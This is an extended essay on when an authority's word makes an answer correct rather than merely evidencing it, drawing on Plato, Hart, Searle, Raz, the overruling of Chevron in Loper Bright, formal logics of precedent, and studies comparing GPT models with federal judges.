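# When an authority's word helps make an answer correct, and what deference should mean for AI

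## Two ways an authority can bear on the correct answer

To defer to an authority is to adopt its answer because the authority gave it. People routinely defer to doctors, courts, dictionaries and railway timetables. Many now put the same questions to AI systems, whose developers must decide how much weight the reply should give to an official ruling or an expert's opinion. An authority's word can bear on the correct answer in two different ways, and whether deference is the right response depends on which one applies.

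Suppose that a statute forbids vehicles in public parks, and a country's supreme court rules that an electric scooter is a vehicle under the statute. Before the ruling, lawyers could argue the point either way. After it, the correct answer is that the law bars electric scooters from public parks, and the ruling is part of what makes that answer correct. Now suppose that a famous mathematician says that 8,051 is prime. The mathematician's record gives a listener good reason to believe the claim, but it is false because 8,051 is 83 times 97, and nothing the mathematician says can change that.

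The court in this example has *constitutive authority*, meaning that its pronouncement is part of what makes the answer correct. The mathematician has *evidential authority*, meaning that the pronouncement is evidence that the answer is correct but does not make it so. Nobody has either kind of authority on every question. The supreme court cannot make it true that scooters endanger pedestrians, while the mathematician, as editor of a journal, can make it true that the journal has accepted a paper. A *status question* is about which rule, ruling, recommendation or definition is in force at a given place and date. A *merits question* is about what is true, or what would be best, regardless of what is in force. "May I ride here?" is usually a status question and "Should the city let people ride here?" is a merits question, though people often phrase one kind as the other.

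An authority's word also has a *scope*, meaning the places, dates, people and subjects over which it counts. Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, describe authority as relational because it holds over certain people and on certain matters. For example, a French court's reading of a French statute does not determine the law for a rider in Lisbon.

### Which comes first, the verdict or the fact

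The classic way to tell the two kinds of authority apart comes from Plato's *Euthyphro*. Socrates asks Euthyphro to explain what holiness is, and Euthyphro replies that the holy is whatever is dear to the gods. Socrates points out that the gods quarrel about right and wrong, so the same act might be dear to Zeus and hateful to Cronus, which would make it both holy and unholy. Euthyphro then changes his answer to what *all* the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love the holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it.

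Euthyphro does not follow, so Socrates gives a more everyday example. A thing is carried because somebody carries it, not the other way around. Likewise, a thing is beloved because somebody loves it. But Euthyphro agrees that the gods love the holy because it is holy. Being holy and being dear to the gods are therefore different properties, even if everything that has one also has the other. Euthyphro has named something that happens to holiness, but he has not said what holiness is.

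A perfect record does not turn evidential authority into constitutive authority. A mathematician who had never been wrong about whether a number is prime would still only be reporting a fact about that number. The gods' disagreement refutes Euthyphro's first definition only because no god's verdict has a limited scope. Two supreme courts can read the same treaty in opposite ways and each settle the law in its own country, while two mathematicians who disagree about whether 8,051 is prime cannot both be right. Euthyphro simply concedes that the gods love the holy because it is holy, but a believer who thinks that divine commands create moral duties would reject this. In a disputed case, Socrates' question identifies the issue, but someone still has to argue for an answer.

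### The scorer who is final but can be wrong

In law, the corresponding dispute is over the slogan that the law is whatever the courts say it is. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a game to argue against this slogan in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961).

At first the players keep score themselves. Each applies the scoring rule as honestly as possible, and they mostly agree. Then they appoint an official scorer and adopt a further rule that makes the scorer's rulings final. A player's own count no longer affects the result, and in that sense the score is what the scorer says it is. But the scorer still has a duty to apply the scoring rule. A scorer who records a run when the batsman never moved has made a mistake, even though the run still counts.

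Hart contrasts this with an imaginary game of "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is whatever the scorer chooses. The scorer in that game could not be wrong, and a player who announced a score could only be predicting what the scorer would say. In cricket, a player who calls out the score is applying the same rule as the scorer, but without official standing. The game is still cricket if the scorer makes some bad rulings. If bad rulings became frequent, or the scorer repudiated the rule and the players went along with it, the game would have become scorer's discretion. The possibility of this change is no evidence that it has already happened, just as promises bind people now even though everyone might one day start to break them.

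Courts have more room than scorers. Rules in general language have what Hart calls an open texture: a core of plain cases and a fringe where the words give out. (The rule about vehicles in the park is his example. A motor-car is plainly a vehicle; roller skates and a toy electric car are less plain.) In the fringe a court has to choose, and later courts treat the choice as precedent. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* quotes his later description of this power as a "limited law-creating discretion". Constitutive authority therefore takes two forms in Hart's picture. A ruling in the core can be a plain mistake that nevertheless stands. A ruling in the fringe may settle something that had no settled answer before. (Whether judges ever really run out of law in this way is what Ronald Dworkin disputed with him.)

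In Hart's theory, the court gets its standing from a rule of recognition, the ultimate rule by which the officials of a legal system identify its laws. In the passage that introduces the idea, reproduced in *In Defense of Hart*, the rule picks out features that are a "conclusive affirmative indication" that some other rule belongs to the system. In Britain, the rule is roughly that whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. No higher rule makes the rule of recognition valid. It exists because officials accept and use it, and an observer can find out whether they do. Status questions therefore depend ultimately on what officials in a given place treat as binding, so a person can often answer one by looking it up.

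John Roberts, the US chief justice, has likened judges to umpires, and critics have replied that judging is less mechanical than that. *Calling Balls and Strikes* (2026) argues that both sides misunderstand baseball, because umpires interpret too, guided by shared practices and unwritten principles about how the game should be played. If that is right, the fringe of unsettled cases in baseball is wider than it seems. Hart's distinction still holds, because it requires only a core of settled meaning. For example, a pitch that goes over the batter's head without a swing is not a strike on anyone's understanding of the practice.

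### How a pronouncement makes something so

Hart's scorer shows how a final ruling can be mistaken, but the American philosopher John Searle explains more clearly how a ruling can make something the case to begin with. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle separates rules that regulate an activity people would carry on anyway from rules that create the activity. He calls the second kind constitutive rules, which have the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a certain position of the knight counts as check, and a piece of paper counts as twenty euros. The formula can be applied repeatedly: certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering the sentence counts as a promise, the promise counts as a contract, and the contract counts as a marriage. Unlike a pocket knife, which cuts because of its physical structure, a banknote buys things only because people collectively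 accept that it has the status of money.

Searle later loosened his formula "X counts as Y in context C." A group that won't decide anything until Sally arrives is treating her as the boss without any prior rule, and a corporation is a Y with no physical X underneath it. Every case still involves a kind of speech act he calls a declaration, which makes something so by representing it as so, as when a chair adjourns a meeting by saying "The meeting is adjourned."

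Scope here means roughly the C in Searle's formula. The formula also shows why the mathematician has no such power. If people agreed to count 8,051 as "prime", they would change the meaning of the word, but 83 would still divide the number.

Verdicts are an awkward case because "guilty" seems both to report a fact and to create one. *Final But Not Infallible* (1998) explains that Searle accepted that umpires' calls and verdicts do both, since some institutions need arguments about the facts to end so that the next step can go ahead. The legal theorist D. W. P. Ruiter found a paradox in this. If the verdict makes the accused guilty, then its report of guilt is true even when the accused did nothing. *Final But Not Infallible* avoids the paradox by separating two discussions. In the dispute between the parties, the judge ends the matter by declaring a verdict. In a further discussion with anyone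 who doubts the decision, the judge is asserting something and giving reasons for it, and the assertion can be false. This amounts to giving "guilty" a status sense, convicted, and a merits sense, did it. A verdict makes the accused guilty in the status sense but is only evidence that they are guilty in the merits sense.

In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) draws a parallel distinction between procedures. A criminal trial is his example of *imperfect procedural justice*, because there is an independent standard for the right outcome (convict only those who committed the offence) but no procedure that is sure to meet it. Dividing a cake comes closer to perfection, since the standard is an equal split and having the person who cuts take the last piece will achieve it. In *pure procedural justice* there is no independent standard. After a series of fair bets,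 made freely and without cheating, whatever distribution of cash results is fair. Rawls adds that someone must actually carry out the procedure, so a distribution is not fair merely because fair bets could have produced it. This condition matters for authorities too, since a court has not ruled on a case that nobody brought, even if its ruling would have been certain.

Most constitutive authorities only *partly* make an answer correct, and a court's final ruling is an example. The facts limit the court. It can hold that scooters are vehicles, but it cannot make it true that a particular rider was in the park on Tuesday evening. The text of the statute also limits it. If the court held that a bus is not a vehicle, buses could lawfully enter the park until someone overturned the ruling, but the court would still have misread the statute. Finally, an authority's own powers have limits. A passer-by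 who shouts "guilty" from the public gallery cannot convict anyone, and an accused person may argue that the judge had no jurisdiction and so no power to declare anything in the case.

### Authority over action and authority over belief

Much recent legal philosophy takes its account of authority from Joseph Raz, who was mainly interested in how a person should reason once an authority has spoken. He distinguished practical authorities, who guide what people do, from theoretical authorities, who guide what people believe. In *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, Hershovitz uses a police officer directing traffic as an example of the first and a meteorologist as an example of the second.

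Raz's central idea about practical authority is *pre-emption*: an authority's directive replaces a person's own reasons on the matter rather than being added to them. Suppose an officer waves a driver to the left, but the driver knows that the road to the right is shorter. On Raz's view, the driver should follow the signal instead of weighing it against the shorter route. *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (McMyler, 2014) quotes Raz's thesis that the normal justification for this is that people will comply better with the reasons they already have by following the directives than by working things out alone. Drivers already have reason not to collide, and they are more likely to avoid collisions by following an officer who can see all four roads.

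The distinction between practical and theoretical authority only loosely matches the one between constitutive and evidential authority. The officer's signal changes what drivers are required to do, whereas a climate scientist's testimony doesn't change the climate. Yet Raz thought that expert advice should also pre-empt a layperson's own assessment of the evidence. Pre-emption is a view about how to reason, while the constitutive/evidential distinction concerns what makes the answer correct. Someone may therefore sensibly let a weather forecast replace their own reading of the clouds, even though the forecast can still turn out to be wrong.

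Pre-emption is disputed for both belief and action. McMyler doubts that there can be pre-emptive reasons for belief in Raz's sense, because Raz treats pre-emptive reasons as second-order reasons, which bear on whether to act for other reasons, and it is hard to see what would play that role for evidence. Philosophers also disagree about whether a layperson should replace private evidence with an expert's word or merely supplement it. Even for action, Noam Gur has denied that it is reasonable to exclude valid reasons completely. David Enoch holds that a directive changes the circumstances and so triggers reasons that people already had. Enoch's account fits constitutive authority well, because the ruling creates a new fact about what the law requires, and a rider who already had reason to obey the law now has reason to go round the park. The distinction between the two kinds of authority does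 not depend on which of these philosophers is right.

### Three tests

Three questions help to classify an unfamiliar case.

- **The error test.** Could everyone with the final say be wrong about this?
- **The date test.** Does the answer change on the day of the announcement?
- **The border test.** Does the answer change across a border?

| Question | Could everyone with the final say be wrong? | Does it change on the day? | Does it change across a border? |
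|---|---|---|---|
| Must scooters stay out of the park, as the law stands? | Not while the ruling is in force | Yes | Yes |
| Did the court read the statute well? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the defendant stand convicted? | Not while the verdict stands | Yes | Sometimes |
| Did the defendant do it? | Yes | No | No |
| Is 8,051 prime? | Yes | No | No |

The date and border tests need some care. If a respected banker announces that a rival bank is unsound, depositors may rush to withdraw their money, and by evening the bank is unsound. The answer changed because the depositors reacted, not because any rule made the banker's remark count as insolvency. The date test should therefore hold people's reactions fixed. The border test has limits too. Rainfall changes across borders for reasons unrelated to authority, and a body whose scope is the whole world can settle a status question that has the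 same answer everywhere, so failing the border test proves little by itself. The error test is the most dependable of the three, provided the question is precise enough. "Is the court right about scooters?" is not, because it could belong to the first or second row of the table.

### A professor who is right 95% of the time

Evidential authority can be strong, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how strong. Suppose that a reader thinks a certain mathematical statement 30% likely to be true, and that a professor then endorses it. Assume that the professor endorses 95% of true statements of this sort and 5% of false ones, and that these rates hold whatever evidence the reader already had. Then

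P(true, given the endorsement) = (0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70) = 0.285 / 0.320 ≈ 0.89.

The reader began with odds of 3 to 7 that the statement was true. An endorsement is 19 times as likely if the statement is true as if it is false, so the odds become 57 to 7. Someone's word has reasonably moved the reader a long way, from 30% to 89%.

The 89% figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If the statement is unusually hard and the professor is right only 70% of the time on such statements, the reader should end at 50%. A second professor with the same record who worked independently would raise the 89% to above 99%, but one who merely repeated the first professor's opinion would add nothing. Selective reporting can lower the figure the most. Suppose an advocate consulted twenty such professors, each judging independently, and reports only that at least one endorsed the statement.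 There is about a 64% chance that at least one would endorse it even if it were false, so the reader should move only from 30% to about 40%.

Now someone produces a proof, and a proof checker, a program that verifies each logical step, accepts it. Suppose this is a million times more likely if the statement is true than if it is false. A reader who started at the original 30% should now put the odds at more than 400,000 to 1 in favour. If the professor then changes sides and rejects the statement, the odds fall by a factor of 19, to about 22,500 to 1, and the reader should still be more than 99.99% sure. If the proof were certainly correct, the professor's opinion would make no difference, because its value was as a stand-in for the mathematical reasons, which the reader now has.

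A reader might think it 30% likely that the park statute covers scooters before the supreme court holds that it does. A valid ruling settles what is now in force, so this reader should not merely move to 89%, and the court's record as a reader of statutes is irrelevant. (It would matter if the question were whether the court had read the statute well.) The reader can still be uncertain whether the court issued the ruling, whether it had the power to, whether the ruling covers this park and this date, and whether it has since undergone *supersession*, the loss of force when a later ruling or statute overrules, repeals or replaces it. These are ordinary questions of fact, and Bayes' rule applies to evidence about them. A lawyer who reports the ruling is an evidential authority on a status question, so a reader who starts at 30% and has not seen the ruling should be 89% sure after hearing of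 it from a lawyer with the professor's error rates.

Training exposes language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to both kinds of authority. Developers first run a model over enormous numbers of documents and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to whatever word or word fragment comes next. At this stage the model learns to predict judgments, textbooks and forum arguments alike, whether or not they are correct. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer receives a score called the reward, and the developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The reward may come from human raters, or from a second model that imitates the raters' preferences. A *verifiable reward* comes from an automatic check, such as a proof checker, a set of tests for a computer program,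 or a comparison with a known answer. A proof checker can verify a theorem without relying on anyone's word. But a stored answer to a status question was correct at a particular place and date, and unless somebody updates it, the comparison will keep rewarding that answer after the rule has changed.

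## Law: when a court's ruling settles the answer

Until 28 June 2024, an American trial judge who thought that a federal agency had misread an ambiguous statute often had to apply the agency's reading anyway. That day, the US Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* overruled *Chevron*, the forty-year-old precedent that required this. A statute's ambiguity was no longer a reason for judges to accept the agency's reading, although Congress had not amended any statute.

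The dispute was about whether herring boats had to pay for the observers they carried. Federal law lets the National Marine Fisheries Service require fishing boats to carry observers, who collect data for conservation. The statute names three groups of vessels that must pay for their observers, but does not mention the Atlantic herring fishery. In 2020 the Service adopted a rule that made herring boats pay on some trips. It estimated the cost at up to $710 a day, enough to cut an owner's annual returns by as much as a fifth. Several fishing businesses sued, arguing that the statute gave the Service no such power. Two federal appeals courts applied *Chevron* and ruled for the Service.

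### From binding to persuasive

The question in *Chevron* (1984) was what the Clean Air Act meant by a "stationary source" of pollution. Anyone who modified a stationary source needed a permit. The Environmental Protection Agency let states treat a whole plant as one source, so a company could avoid the permit by offsetting new emissions from one machine with cuts at another. The Court upheld this reading using a two-step test. A judge first used the ordinary tools of interpretation to determine whether Congress had addressed the precise question. If it had, its answer controlled. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even one the judge would otherwise have rejected.

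An agency could change its reading, and the new one then bound the courts as the old one had. After *Brand X* (2005), an agency's reading could even displace a court's earlier interpretation, unless the court had held that the statute was unambiguous. The Court also added exceptions, such as one for questions of great economic and political significance, and it last deferred to an agency under *Chevron* in 2016. Outside the exceptions, an agency with a reasonable reading had constitutive authority over what the statute required.

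Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, relied mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires a reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". Under *Chevron*, courts treated ambiguity in a statute as a sign that Congress wanted the agency to decide. Roberts replied that such ambiguity is often accidental, and that judges resolve ambiguities themselves in cases that involve no agency. In his view, even an impenetrable statute has "a single, best meaning", and no other reading is permissible.

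Justice Elena Kagan's dissent gave examples of statutes that are hard to believe have a single best meaning. In one, Congress ordered two agencies to reduce aircraft noise over the Grand Canyon to achieve "substantial restoration of the natural quiet". The order leaves open how much noise is compatible with natural quiet, over how much of the park, and for how many hours a day. Kagan argued that Congress had not chosen among the reasonable answers, and that it would rather leave the choice to an expert agency under an elected president than to a court. Roberts accepted that Congress can hand such choices to agencies and often does. Kagan would presume that it has done so when a statute is ambiguous, whereas Roberts wants the court to find the delegation in the statute. The Grand Canyon order shows that some statutes leave real choices open, but it does not show that ambiguity is a reliable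 sign of such choices.

Agencies kept *Skidmore* respect, named after *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944). Under *Skidmore*, the weight of an agency's reading depends on the thoroughness of its consideration, the validity of its reasoning, its consistency over time, and whatever else gives the reading "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". This fairly describes evidential authority, since a reading that has stayed the same since the statute's enactment is better evidence than one the agency adopted last year after holding the opposite. Under *Chevron*, by contrast, the newest reading prevailed if it was permissible.

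Agencies still have some constitutive authority. Congress sometimes expressly gives an agency the power to define a term. For example, the minimum-wage law exempts certain companions for elderly or infirm people and lets the Secretary of Labor define those terms. Other statutes tell an agency to do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable". In both cases, the Supreme Court explained, judges must identify the limits of the agency's power and check that it reasoned properly within them, but they must respect its choice. The 1946 Act also requires courts to be deferential when they review an agency's factual findings and policy decisions.

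### What the ruling left in place

A court can abandon a rule and leave most of its results in force. When the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, it stated that earlier holdings that particular agency actions were lawful still stand, including the Clean Air Act holding in *Chevron* itself. A holding's reliance on *Chevron* is not enough reason to overturn it. Roberts described that objection as "just an argument that the precedent was wrongly decided". The EPA's whole-plant reading therefore remained lawful on 29 June 2024, even though the Court had abandoned the method it had used to uphold that reading.

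Lawyers sort precedents by whether a later court must follow them. A court must follow a *binding* precedent even if it disagrees, typically because a higher court in the same system decided it. Some courts must also follow their own earlier decisions. A *persuasive* precedent, such as a ruling from another state or country, counts only as far as the court finds its reasoning convincing. *Loper Bright* moved agencies' readings of statutes from something like binding precedent to something like persuasive precedent.

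In a binding decision, only the *holding* is binding, meaning the court's answer to the question it had to decide and the reasoning essential to that answer. The rest is *dictum*, which Justice Neil Gorsuch, quoting Francis Bacon in a concurring opinion, called "the vapours and fumes of law". In *Loper Bright*, the Court had agreed to consider only whether to overrule or clarify *Chevron*, and it sent both cases back without deciding whether the herring boats must pay. It would therefore be wrong to summarize the decision as a ruling that the fees were illegal. A lawyer could argue that the assurance about earlier decisions was dictum, since no such decision was before the Court, but a trial judge would be unwise to act on that argument.

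The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* predicted that the ruling would matter most in the lower courts, which were still using *Chevron* when it was overruled. The clearest example so far concerns internet providers. Under *Chevron*, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the Federal Communications Commission's classification of broadband as a telecommunications service in 2016, and upheld the opposite classification in 2019. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, instead looked for the best reading of the statute, concluded that broadband is an information service, and set aside the Commission's net neutrality rules.

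Agencies can still win without *Chevron*. In July 2025 a federal trial judge in Rhode Island reheard one of the two herring cases, interpreted the statute independently, and upheld the observer fees. The same year, the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, a dispute over junk faxes, that a trial judge need not follow the Commission's reading of the statute, though the reading deserves appropriate respect. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a 2025 decision about a railway in Utah, the Court told judges to defer substantially to an agency's decisions about how far an environmental study should go, since those are mainly decisions of fact and policy.

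### One question, three dates, three people

Suppose somebody asks whether a court must accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The table gives the answers of a trial judge, the Supreme Court, and a legal scholar who agrees with Roberts about what the 1946 Act requires.

| Who answers | 1983 | 27 June 2024 | 29 June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial judge with a case to decide | Generally no | Yes, where *Chevron* applies | No |
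| Supreme Court with a case to decide | Generally no, but it may change the rule | Only if it decides to keep *Chevron* | No, but it may change the rule again |
| Scholar asked what the Act requires | No | No | No |

The trial judge's answer changes twice because the judge faces a status question. The scholar's answer stays the same, since it addresses a merits question about an Act whose relevant words date from 1946. (A scholar who sided with Kagan would be just as consistent in defending *Chevron* on all three dates.) If asked which doctrine the courts were applying, the scholar would give the same answers as the judge.

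In early 2024, a well-informed observer could have seen that the Supreme Court was likely to overrule *Chevron*. The Court had not deferred under it for eight years, and several justices had attacked it in print. But a trial judge who acted on that forecast would have made a legal error, because only the Supreme Court can overrule its own precedents, and lower courts must follow even a weakened one until it does.

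In *Brown v. Allen* (1953), a case about federal review of state criminal convictions, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a super-Supreme Court would reverse a good share of the Supreme Court's own reversals of state courts, and that "we are infallible only because we are final". Taken literally, the remark about infallibility is false. The Court itself thinks its final rulings can be mistaken, since the majority in *Loper Bright* called *Chevron* "fundamentally misguided". But Jackson's point holds for status questions. Like Hart's official scorer, a court of last resort can be wrong about the rule it is applying and still settle the result. Even then the finality is provisional, since the Court can overrule itself and Congress can rewrite a statute it thinks the Court has misread.

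### Do courts make the law or find it?

If the Supreme Court decided *Chevron* wrongly in 1984, the ruling may still have been the law for forty years, or everybody may only have thought it was. Which is true depends on what judges are doing when they decide a case.

On the older common-law view, which Gorsuch's concurrence sets out, judges find law that already exists. The seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale and the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that a decision binds the parties to the case but is only evidence of the law for everyone else. A long line of consistent decisions is strong evidence because it draws on many minds, while a single decision may be a mistake. A court that overrules a mistaken precedent is correcting a misstatement of the law, so the overruled case was wrong from the start. This view makes courts evidential authorities on general law, but it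 has trouble explaining why a trial judge must follow a higher court's ruling that the judge has good reason to think mistaken. Gorsuch acknowledged that his account was mainly about the force of precedent between courts of equal rank, not between higher and lower courts.

Hart holds that a legal rule has a core of plain cases and an unsettled fringe, so judges can both find law and make it. An overruled decision may have got a clear rule wrong, or it may have been a legitimate choice in the fringe that a later court replaced with a different one. Either way, it was in force until the later court overruled it.

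The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied that judges ever have to choose in this way. In *Law's Empire* (1986) and earlier essays, he argued that the law includes the principles that best fit and justify a community's legal practice as a whole, and that even hard cases almost always have a right answer, even if nobody can prove it. One of his main examples is *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a New York court refused to let a grandson inherit from the grandfather he had poisoned, although the statute on wills made no exception for murderers. In Dworkin's account, the judges enforced a principle already in the law, that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Hart could reply that the principle was one respectable consideration among several, and that the court made law by adopting it. On Dworkin's view, an overruled decision was usually wrong from the start. But the right answer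 can change as decisions accumulate, because the best interpretation has to fit them.

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, proposed a more practical definition of law in *The Path of the Law* (1897): "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". This definition suits a client who wants to know the legal consequences of an action. On this view, an overruled case was a good basis for predictions until it stopped being one, and it could not have been right or wrong in any other sense. The definition works badly for a judge who asks what the law is, because the judge wants a reason for deciding one way or the other, and a prediction of the judge's own behaviour is not a reason.

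These theories imply different replies from a language model that someone asks "What is the law?"

- **Hart:** the model should report the rule in force, and should say that the law is unsettled when the question falls in the fringe.
- **Dworkin:** it should argue for the best interpretation even where no court has ruled, and present the result as what the law already is.
- **Holmes:** it should give odds, and first ask which court will hear the case. In early 2024 the forecast for a trial court would have differed sharply from the forecast for the Supreme Court.
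- **Blackstone:** it should weigh the whole line of decisions and be ready to say that a recent one misstates the law.

The four replies are the same for most everyday questions but differ in hard cases, and the two main opinions in *Loper Bright* differ in a similar way. Roberts's claim that every statute has a single best meaning resembles Dworkin's right-answer thesis, although Dworkin would have looked for that meaning partly in political morality, while Roberts looks for it in the text as Congress enacted it. Kagan's claim that Congress's instructions sometimes leave a question open is close to Hart's view. If Kagan is right, then before the agencies acted, the correct answer to how quiet the Grand Canyon had to be was that the law did not yet specify it. When a user needs to act, a model does best to give the rule in force first and to label any forecast of a different rule, or argument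 for one, as such.

### Precedents as rankings of reasons

Hart was fairly vague about how one decision in the fringe controls the next. The philosopher John Horty has a more exact account, in which a precedent establishes a ranking of reasons. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026), a paper on training legal AI systems with formal checks, illustrates this account with the rule against vehicles in the park.

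Suppose a court has held that a moped is a prohibited vehicle. One reason for the prohibition was that a moped has a motor and can reach speeds that endanger pedestrians. A reason against was that people ride mopeds for recreation. The court's ruling ranked the first reason above the second. Under that ranking, the next court must call a motorised scooter a vehicle, because the same two reasons apply. It must not call a child's tricycle a vehicle, because only the recreational reason applies. An ambulance raises a reason that no court has weighed, the need to reach an emergency, so the court may decide either way, and its decision will add to the ranking for later courts.

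On this account, a court can both find and make law in a single decision, because it must respect the existing ranking but may extend it. Heydari and Leowald infer that the area of free choice should narrow as precedents accumulate, which is plausible if no new reasons arise. But advocates are paid to find new reasons. For example, a scooter might automatically slow to walking pace near pedestrians, which would be a reason the court did not consider in the moped case.

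A simpler version of Horty's theory, the result model, uses only factors and outcomes. If a side has won a case, it must also win any new case that is at least as strong for it. The model assumes that past decisions are consistent, but real ones sometimes aren't. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives an example with two past cases about stolen trade secrets. In both, the plaintiff had protected the secret and the product was easy to reverse-engineer. In the first, the plaintiff had also disclosed the secret to outsiders, and the plaintiff won. In the second, the defendant had obtained the secret by deceit. The defendant won, although the plaintiff's position was stronger than in the first case. A third case combines all four factors. It is stronger for the plaintiff than the first case and stronger for the defendant than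 the second, so the precedents require both sides to win.

### A logic of overruling

Facts alone cannot resolve that conflict, so Di Florio and colleagues add the date of each decision and the rank of the court. They write O(c′, c) when court c′ has the power to overrule court c, and define it as follows:

O(c′, c) holds if and only if c′ is a higher court than c, or c′ and c are the same court and its own past decisions do not bind it.

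The other definitions build on this one.

- A case is **overruled** if a later court with overruling power over the first court decided a case to which it was relevant, reached the opposite result, and did not itself decide *per incuriam*.
- A case is ***per incuriam*** (Latin for "through lack of care") if it went against a precedent that bound it at the time and had no adequate precedent on its side. The precedent it ignored must not have been validly overruled already, and if that precedent was itself *per incuriam*, it must have come from a higher court. Any precedent that the case did follow must have been defective, or else weaker than the one it ignored, because it came from a lower court or was an older decision of the same court.
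- A precedent is **binding** if it is relevant and earlier, comes from a court whose decisions bind the present one, has not been overruled, and is not a *per incuriam* decision of the present court.

If binding precedents still conflict, the highest court's decision prevails, or the latest decision if they come from the same court. The definitions refer to one another, so a program has to trace the chain of cases. For instance, a *per incuriam* decision cannot overrule anything, so a precedent it seemed to overrule regains its force.

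In their main example, the English High Court has a new case and six relevant precedents, four for the plaintiff and two for the defendant. One on each side comes from a county court, whose decisions are not binding precedent. Of the plaintiff's other three, the UK Supreme Court decided one but later overruled it in a ruling for the defendant. A lower court decided another after that ruling and contradicted it, so that decision is *per incuriam*. The plaintiff is left with one valid precedent, from a lower court, against the Supreme Court's later ruling, so the defendant must win. A system that counted precedents, or learned which outcome appeared most often in legal texts, would get the case wrong.

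Under these definitions, as the table implied, an American trial judge's refusal to apply *Chevron* on 27 June 2024 would have been *per incuriam*. The next day's ruling would not have cured it, because an overruling excuses only later decisions. "Overruled" here means only that a precedent has lost its force, not that it was wrong, so followers of Hart, Dworkin and Holmes could all use the same program. But someone has to tell the program which cases are relevant to which, and lawyers often disagree about that.

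### Judges and GPT on the same cases

Two experiments at the University of Chicago compared language models with federal judges on cases where the legally correct result was supposed to be clear. In the first, *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that an earlier study had put to 31 US federal judges. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), the materials came from a real war crimes case at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The experiment independently varied whether the papers portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students who had done the same experiment resembled GPT-4o. Prompting the model to act more like a human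 judge did not work.

The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. The task was to decide which state's law applies when a driver gives a friend a lift and the friend is injured in an accident. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, Posner and Saran varied the place of the accident, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to apply a *rule* or a *standard*. A rule specifies the deciding fact, such as where the accident happened, while a standard requires a judgment, such as which state has the closest connection to the dispute. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in 100% of cases and the judges in 52%. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to a passage of the paper quoted on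 Hacker News.

Posner and Saran suggested in the first study that the judges' departures might be a strength rather than errors. In a passage that the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes, they point out that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral or social results. They also argue that if GPT decides like a student, and students are worse judges than professionals, then GPT is a worse judge too. This second argument is weak, because students may be worse than judges at managing trials, weighing witnesses and writing opinions but just as good at applying a precedent to agreed facts.

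The first argument is better, but it changes the question. Whether the precedent covers the case is a status question, and a judge who lets sympathy decide it has made a mistake. Whether the judge should follow the precedent when the result is harsh is a merits question, and GPT-4o's consistency proves nothing about that. One way to tell wisdom from error is to check whether the departures cluster in cases where the rule works badly, as wise ones should, or are scattered, as errors should be. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a lecture in which Posner described the judges' outcomes in the accident experiment as inconsistent and noted occasional mistakes of fact and law. That looks more like error, at least under the rule. Under the standard, some of the disagreement may be the legitimate kind that Hart expected in the fringe, so a score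 of 52% may understate how well the judges did.

Both samples were small. With 31 judges spread over four versions of the war crimes case, each version had about eight. Posner also suggested that the models are formalist because they learn from published opinions, where judges present their decisions as following from the law and rarely mention sympathy or politics, even when these made a difference. A model trained on such opinions may learn more about how judges justify decisions than about how they reach them.

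### A correct answer with no standing

Even if a model's readings of the law were always right, they would not settle anything. A decision by one of the 61 judges in a real case binds the parties unless a higher court reverses it, even if the judge picked the wrong state's law. GPT-5's answer binds nobody even when it is correct, because no official treats a model's output as a source of law. A model that answers "What is the law?" is therefore an evidential authority on a status question, like a lawyer giving advice.

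Some judges already use models in this role. Lord Justice Birss, of the English Court of Appeal, put a ChatGPT summary into a judgment after recognising it as correct. Judge Kevin Newsom, of a US appeals court, asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He reported the reply in a concurring opinion, though the point did not decide the case. Other courts are warier. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, remarked, quoting a senator, that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026).

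In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein object even to the advisory use. They report that small changes to a prompt or a setting can flip a model's interpretation, and argue that nobody has shown that the outputs measure what words mean to the people who use them. Better models and tests could answer both complaints, but not their further objection that a persuasive text alone is not a legitimate act of interpretation. They argue that people accept a judge's opinion partly because it is the product of a judge's reasoning.

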